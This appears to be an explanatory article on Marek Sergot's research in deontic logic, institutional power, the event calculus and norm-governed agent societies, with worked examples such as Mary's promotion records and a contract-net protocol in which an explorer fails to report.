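Sergot's 2001 paper, *A Computational Theory of Normative Positions*, generalised the method to any number of agents and to several related states of affairs at once, such as a fence at the front and another at the back. It also separated the method of listing positions from the particular logic of obligation and action, so that anyone who dislikes standard deontic logic can substitute a weaker one. When a brings about neither F nor its opposite, the paper distinguishes whether F is true or false, because the rules may permit one and not the other. For two agents, this raises the number of positions from 127 to 255.

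Sergot's program Norman-G automates the analysis, which would otherwise mean going through 255 formulas by hand. In the library example, b must return the book, and the user answers whether a, another person, is permitted to return it and, if so, whether a is also permitted not to. The answers show whether a has a duty to return the book, may choose, or must not return it. As with query-the-user, the user answers only the questions that are still open.

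Sergot also shows how positions fit into ordinary rules. In Ronald Lee's example of a university car park, administrators may park freely, faculty need a permit, and students must park off campus. Lee wrote rules of the form "if these conditions hold, parking is permitted". Sergot keeps the form but puts a normative position in the conclusion. Whoever writes the rule must then decide, for example, whether the gatekeeper may stop an administrator from parking. The same questions come up if the car park is a computer file and the cars are entries someone wants to store in it. Jones and Sergot had already applied the theory to access control (the rules about who may use which parts of a computer system) in *Formal Specification of Security Requirements using the Theory of Normative Positions* (1992).

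Sergot acknowledges that the theory has large gaps. It does not record to whom someone owes a duty, although that was central to Hohfeld's account of rights. It also omits what Hohfeld called power, the capacity to change other people's rights and duties.

### The priest who may not marry them

Jones and Sergot analysed power in their 1996 paper *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power*. When a priest says certain words in the right circumstances, two people become married. The words have this effect because an institution, the church or the state, treats saying them as marrying the couple. This differs from the way a push causes a door to open.

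Barker and colleagues use the example of a priest to separate power from permission. A church may forbid a priest to marry a particular couple. If he marries them anyway, he breaks a rule, but the church may still regard the marriage as valid. A program that recorded only what the priest was permitted to do would wrongly conclude that the couple were still single. Power also differs from practical ability, because most adults can say the words of the ceremony, but only someone who holds the right office can marry a couple by saying them.

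The paper introduces a conditional, A ⇒ₛ B, for "A counts as B in institution s". A second operator, Dₛ(B), means that B holds as far as s is concerned. The main axioms connect the two:

- If A counts as B in s, then s accepts "if A, then B": (A ⇒ₛ B) → Dₛ(A → B).
- If A counts as B in s, and A is in fact true, then A also holds as far as s is concerned: (A ⇒ₛ B) → (A → Dₛ(A)).

Together they mean that if A counts as B and A happens, then B holds as far as s is concerned. Jones and Sergot deliberately avoid making B true without qualification, since a church may regard two people as married when the state does not. Further axioms combine conditionals. For example, if A counts as B and also as C, it counts as both together. To express a power, Jones and Sergot put the agency operator on both sides, so that x's bringing about A counts, in s, as x's bringing about B. The agent on the right can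 be someone else, as when a solicitor signs for a client.

According to Barker and colleagues, this was the first analysis of "counts as" in modal logic, the family of logics that includes deontic logic. One weakness is that the conditional doesn't allow exceptions. If raising a hand counts as a bid at an auction, then everyone who raises a hand has made a bid, including someone waving to a friend. The rule's author has to put every qualification into A. Other researchers have therefore moved the idea into defeasible logic, in which an exception can override a rule. Another weakness is that the agency operator represents only results, although how someone does a thing often matters a good deal in institutions. *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, starts from actions instead. Its logic has one construction for a physical action that causes another, and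 a separate one for a physical action that counts as an institutional action when someone in a given role performs it.

The distinction between power and permission proved useful in computer security. A manager may have the power to give staff access to medical records without having permission to read them. With Babak Sadighi, Sergot developed the privilege calculus, a model of access control for systems in which many people can grant and revoke such rights. They also studied organisations that share resources under a contract, and used "entitlement" for a stronger kind of permission. Ordinary permission means only that using a service breaks no rule, and a company that has paid for access wants more than that.

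### Agency and causation

Sergot returned to violation with Alessio Lomuscio, in a setting where engineers could check the results. Their test case was the bit transmission problem, in which a sender has to get a single 0 or 1 to a receiver over a line that may lose messages. Normally the sender repeats the message until an acknowledgement arrives. They asked what happens when one side breaks the protocol by failing to send something it should or sending something it shouldn't. If the receiver might acknowledge a bit that never arrived, the sender can conclude from an acknowledgement that the receiver knows the bit only if it assumes the receiver is following the rules.

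Much of his later work is about the operator "brings it about that", which the theory of normative positions had taken more or less as given. A 2008 technical report is about "unwitting" collective agency. For example, two drivers who enter a narrow bridge from opposite ends together bring about a blockage, though neither would have blocked the bridge alone and neither meant to. The MaRDI portal lists a 2021 paper on different forms of acting collectively.

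*A unified logical framework for reasoning about deontic properties of actions and states* (2023), which Sergot wrote with three co-authors, connects norms about states with norms about actions, which logicians often study separately. The cottage rule that there must be no fence is about a state, while a rule against building fences is about an action. An owner who inherits a fence violates the first rule but not the second. A lawmaker may want one rule to follow from the other.

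His 2024 paper is about actual cause, meaning what brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. In the "seeing to it that" logics he uses, an agent generally sees to something only if the agent's choice guarantees it. This condition is too strict when chance plays a part. Someone who throws a stone at a distant window and happens to hit it has broken the window without guaranteeing that it would break. He calls the paper "a preliminary account" in its subtitle.

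## What is the event calculus, and how did it lead to models of rule-governed agents?

Obligations and powers can begin and end over time. A library borrower, for example, has a duty to return a book from the time they take it out until they hand it back. A program that applies the library's rules therefore has to work out from a record of loans and returns who has to return which books on a given day. Sergot and Kowalski began working on the general problem in the mid-1980s, some years before Sergot turned to deontic logic. The Nationality Act program's rule that citizenship lasts until something ends it was already a special case of their solution.

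Most events change very little. When a university promotes Mary, everyone else keeps their job and the library keeps its books, but a logical description of the promotion that mentions only Mary doesn't imply any of this. Listing everything each event leaves unchanged would be impractical. This is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 in a paper on their situation calculus.

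The situation calculus represents the world as a series of complete snapshots, called situations, and each event turns one situation into the next. One general rule can state that every fact persists unless the event ends it, which avoids writing a separate rule for each fact, but the computer still has to apply the general rule for every event. If Bob acquires a book and a thousand unrelated events follow, the computer has to apply the rule a thousand times to establish that he still has it. Kowalski and Sergot (1986), in *A Logic-based Calculus of Events*, call this "so computationally inefficient as to be intolerable". Ordinary databases avoid this repeated computation by storing only the current state and overwriting whatever has changed. This is fast, but it erases the record of earlier states and works only if people enter events in the order in which they happened.

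The event calculus stores events and derives the facts from them. In the simplified form that is now common, its central rule is that a fact holds at a given time if an earlier event started it and no event has ended it since. In symbols, with F for the fact, T for the time and E for an event:

- holdsAt(F, T) if happens(E, T₁) and T₁ < T and initiates(E, F) and not broken(F, T₁, T)
- broken(F, T₁, T) if happens(E′, T₂) and T₁ ≤ T₂ < T and terminates(E′, F)

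The "not" is negation as failure. These two rules are the same for every subject, and the programmer adds rules for what particular events do. For example, promoting someone from lecturer to professor terminates "she is a lecturer" and initiates "she is a professor".

### Mary's promotion

Kowalski and Sergot's own example is a set of university staff records, entered in this order:

1. Mary started as a lecturer on 10 May 1970.
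2. John left his post as a lecturer on 1 June 1975.
3. Mary left her post as a professor on 1 October 1980.
4. Mary went from lecturer to professor on 1 June 1975.

Suppose someone asks whether Mary was a professor on 16 February 1978. The program looks for an earlier event that made her a professor and finds her promotion on 1 June 1975, although that record arrived last. It then looks for an event between those two dates that ended her professorship. The only candidate, her departure in 1980, is too late, so the "not" succeeds and the answer is yes. If someone asks whether she was still a lecturer on that date, the program finds her appointment in 1970 but also the promotion that ended her lectureship, so the answer is no.

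Suppose it later emerges that Mary left in January 1978 and came back in October 1979. Once somebody adds these two events, the program answers no to the question about February 1978. Nobody has to find and delete the old conclusion, because the program never stored it as a fact.

John's case is harder because the simplified rule needs an event that made him a lecturer. None is on record, so the program concludes that he never was one. The original 1986 version does better because it also reasons backwards in time. It attaches facts to periods, and an event can imply a period before it as well as one after it. John's departure implies that he was a lecturer for a period ending on 1 June 1975, even though its start is unknown. Kowalski and Sergot still found it "more problematic" whether the program should conclude that he was a lecturer on 30 May, two days before he left.

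Because the program works in both directions, it infers from Mary's promotion that she was a professor for a period after 1 June 1975, and from her departure that she was one for a period before 1 October 1980. It assumes that these are the same period unless it can show that something happened in between to affect her rank.

The first formulation was awkward to run because Prolog could find the end of a period only by checking whether two periods were separate, and could check that only by finding the end of the period, so it looped. Kowalski and Sergot fixed this by making the program look directly for an intervening event. They also had to handle gaps in the records. If the records show Jack becoming a professor twice with no departure in between, he must have stopped being a professor at some point between the two. They added rules that infer the unreported ending, and the program drops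 the inferred ending if somebody later reports the real one.

Kowalski (1992), in *Database Updates in the Event Calculus*, kept only the forward reasoning, which let him eliminate the periods and reach a rule very close to the central one above. With this simpler rule, however, missing records can produce nonsense. Suppose Bob gives John a book, and later Mary gives the same book to Bob, but nobody has recorded how Mary got it. Mary's gift ends only Mary's possession, so the rule leaves both John and Bob with the book. Kowalski fixed this by letting any event that starts or ends an incompatible fact stop the earlier fact from persisting. John then keeps the book until Mary gives it to Bob. This is still wrong, since Mary must have had the book before she gave it away, but John and Bob no longer have it at the same time.

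Both versions differ from the situation calculus, which attaches each fact to a snapshot of the whole world and builds the snapshot's name out of all the events that led to it. Adding an event discovered late therefore means renaming every snapshot after it. In the event calculus, events have their own names, so they can be recorded in any order and two can happen at once. They don't need dates either. The 1986 version can represent "John went to the theatre after he came home from work", which gives the order of two events but no time for either.

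### Is it fast enough?

The event calculus needs only one application of its central rule to show that Bob still has his book, but that application includes a search for anything that might have ended his possession. A naive search goes through every event on record, which Kowalski acknowledges is even worse than the situation calculus. His remedy was to work out which facts each event starts and ends as soon as the event is recorded, file it under those facts, and keep each file in chronological order. For a question about the present, the program looks only at the latest entries in the file. For a question about the past, the search time grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. He argued in 1992 that this could rival the efficiency of an ordinary database.

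Kowalski has since become much less optimistic. In his memoir, he writes that the event calculus and other solutions to the frame problem reason correctly about change but are "not efficient enough for most practical applications", because they have to compute or store the whole history of the world. He and Fariba Sadri ran into this problem when they tried to build a practical programming language based on logic. Their language, LPS, keeps only the current state. When an event happens, LPS deletes the facts that it ends, adds the ones it starts and leaves the rest unchanged. The central rule of the event calculus is still true of the complete sequence of states, but the computer no longer uses it in its calculations.

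This is more or less how conventional databases already worked, but with a better logical justification. How much the objection matters depends on whether an application needs past facts. A payroll system needs them if it has to recalculate Mary's salary when a missing record turns up, and deleting them would bring back the problem Kowalski and Sergot set out to solve.

Other researchers kept the history and extended what the calculus could express. Kave Eshghi, one of Kowalski's students, used it for planning by letting the program suggest events that would bring about a desired fact. In the 1990s Murray Shanahan and Rob Miller developed versions that handle gradual change, such as a tank filling with water. A European research project explored using the calculus to manage air traffic.

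### Agents that can't be trusted

Around 2000, many computer scientists expected programs with different owners to negotiate and trade with one another. The main effort to standardise their messages defined a message's meaning partly by the beliefs and intentions of the program that sent it. An outsider can't inspect those, and a seller could gain by having its program misrepresent them. The standard also left it unclear which message in a negotiation created a contract.

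Sergot worked on an alternative with Alexander Artikis, who completed a doctorate on the subject in 2003, and Jeremy Pitt, of Imperial's electrical engineering department. Their 2009 journal paper, *Specifying Norm-Governed Computational Societies*, describes what they call open agent societies. Nobody outside an agent knows how it works, the agents may not share goals, and nobody can predict what they will do. The society's rules therefore refer only to behaviour that others can observe.

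One way to deal with such agents is to make violations impossible, for instance by programming auction software to block every forbidden bid. Jones and Sergot called this "regimentation" in 1993. Artikis and colleagues think opportunities to do this effectively are usually very limited, so a society also needs rules about what happens after a violation.

Their main example is a version of the contract-net protocol, a method from the late 1970s for assigning tasks. A manager calls for proposals, other agents bid, and the manager awards the task to one of them. In their version, the manager is a "cartographer" who wants to buy data on where to find oil, and three "explorers" compete to supply it. The winner must report its results, and the cartographer must then pay.

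In the published run, an explorer called e2 wins the task at time 8. A timeout at time 9 opens the period for reporting and another at time 10 closes it, but e2 never reports. The rules apply to that one action, reporting the result, as follows:

| | Reporting the result, for explorer e2 |
|---|---|
| Able | At all times, since any agent can send any message |
| Empowered | At time 10, after the award and the first timeout |
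| Permitted | At time 10, because these rules permit whatever an agent has the power to do |
| Obliged | At time 10 |
| Sanctioned | From time 11, for failing to report |

Ordinary event calculus rules express each change. The timeout at time 9 initiates the obligation. The timeout at time 10 terminates it and, if e2 is still under the obligation at that moment, initiates the sanction. The same event can remove the obligation and initiate the sanction that depends on it because, under the inequalities in the central rule, a fact still holds at the instant when an event ends it and stops holding only afterwards.

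The difference between ability and power shows up earlier in the run, when another explorer, e1, bids after the deadline. The explorer can still send the message but no longer has the power to bid, so the message has no effect and the cartographer can't award e1 the task.

The example shows the difference between power and permission less clearly, because here an agent is permitted to do exactly what it has the power to do. Artikis and colleagues chose this for simplicity and point to another of their protocols, for formal argument, in which power and permission differ. The sanction is also only a mark against e2's name, but they suggest that a real auction house might respond to misbehaviour by taking away a bidder's power to enter other auctions.

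They wrote the same protocol in a second language, C+, which describes a system as a set of possible states and the steps between them. A program from the University of Texas, the Causal Calculator, can search these for problems before anyone runs the system. With three explorers and at most two rounds of bidding, the longest possible run has 22 steps. They asked whether any run could reach a state in which an agent had to report on a task it had not won, and the Causal Calculator found none. As intended, it also found no state in which an agent had a power without permission to use it.

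The Causal Calculator was too slow to follow a society while it was running, mainly because it had to recompile its description whenever agents joined or left or a new task came up. The event calculus version, which ran in a Prolog program called the Society Visualiser, was fast enough and scaled better as the number of agents grew. However, it could only work out the consequences of events it was given and couldn't search through possible futures. A designer would probably want C+ for checking the rules and the event calculus for applying them.

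Neither language has a built-in idea of permission. In both versions of the protocol, "e2 is permitted to report" is just another fact, and the programmer has to supply all the rules that give it meaning. Sergot and Robert Craven built permission into nC+, an extension of C+. The programmer can classify both states and the steps between them as permitted or not, so nC+ can express a ban on having a fence as well as a ban on building one. The programmer can also specify that one kind of step counts as another, as when banging a gavel counts as closing a meeting. Artikis and colleagues expected that rewriting their examples in an early version of the language would be straightforward, but they had not settled how its notion of permission should fit with obligations and sanctions.

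### Recognising events as they happen

The Society Visualiser turned a list of messages into a running account of who had which powers and duties. Much the same method can turn sensor readings into an account of what people or vehicles are doing. Artikis and Sergot pursued this with Georgios Paliouras, of the Greek research centre Demokritos. In 2010 they applied it to video. Other software identified short activities such as walking, and the event calculus combined them into longer ones such as two people meeting.

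In *Run-time composite event recognition*, Artikis, Sergot and Paliouras (2012) present RTEC (Event Calculus for Run-Time reasoning), a version of the event calculus for data that keeps arriving. RTEC takes a stream of timestamped simple events and outputs a list of more complex events with the periods for which they lasted. The user defines each complex event with rules for what starts and ends it. As an invented example, "dangerous driving" might start when a bus accelerates abruptly on a wet road and end when the bus stops.

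RTEC has several ways to keep up with the data. It calculates whole periods at a time instead of checking each moment separately, and it uses an index to skip events that are irrelevant to every definition. It also reasons only over a limited window of recent events. This partly answers Kowalski's objection, since the program no longer works through the entire history, but an event that arrives after the window has moved on may come too late to count. Within the window, RTEC can use readings that arrive late or that their source has corrected. Kowalski and Sergot wanted this for staff records in 1986, and it is probably more useful for sensors, which send data over unreliable networks all day.

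Artikis has continued this work in Greece. *Formal Models of Complex Event Recognition* (Artikis, 2022), a conference tutorial, treats it as part of a wider field in which programs match patterns in streams of data. One later system uses RTEC to monitor commercial vehicles. It takes in satellite positions, abrupt accelerations and fuel levels, and another component adds the weather and nearby points of interest before RTEC looks for complex events. RTEC is still recognisably the event calculus, since its rules specify which events make a fact start or stop being true, and the fact persists in between.

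From about 2017, Kowalski and his colleagues used LPS, the language that deletes old facts, to write experimental contracts that a computer could run. The program was meant to check whether the parties were keeping to the contract and either issue warnings or carry out some of the obligations itself. They built several prototypes, some connected to the Ethereum blockchain, and concluded that the blockchain was incidental and that readable contracts mattered more. This led them to Logical English, which Kowalski uses in the 2025 revision of his memoir to state the central rule of the event calculus.

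### His views on AI and law

Sergot appears to have made no public statement on machine ethics, AI risk or AI governance. But Barker and colleagues report that a more general view runs through his technical papers, that law and computing can each benefit from the other. Computers can help people apply the law, lawyers can use logic to analyse it, and computer scientists can learn from how the law organises norms and governs social systems.

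The contract-net work is an example of the second kind of learning. The protocol was about twenty years old when Artikis, Sergot and Pitt took it up, and computer scientists did not usually describe it in terms of power, permission and sanctions. Lawyers have long distinguished forbidden acts from void ones, and a designer who knows the distinction will see that a late bid could be either. Pitt and Artikis have since extended the idea of an open agent society to systems that include people as well as programs. They list "computational justice" among the problems still to solve, and argue that computer scientists will need to keep working with lawyers to solve them.
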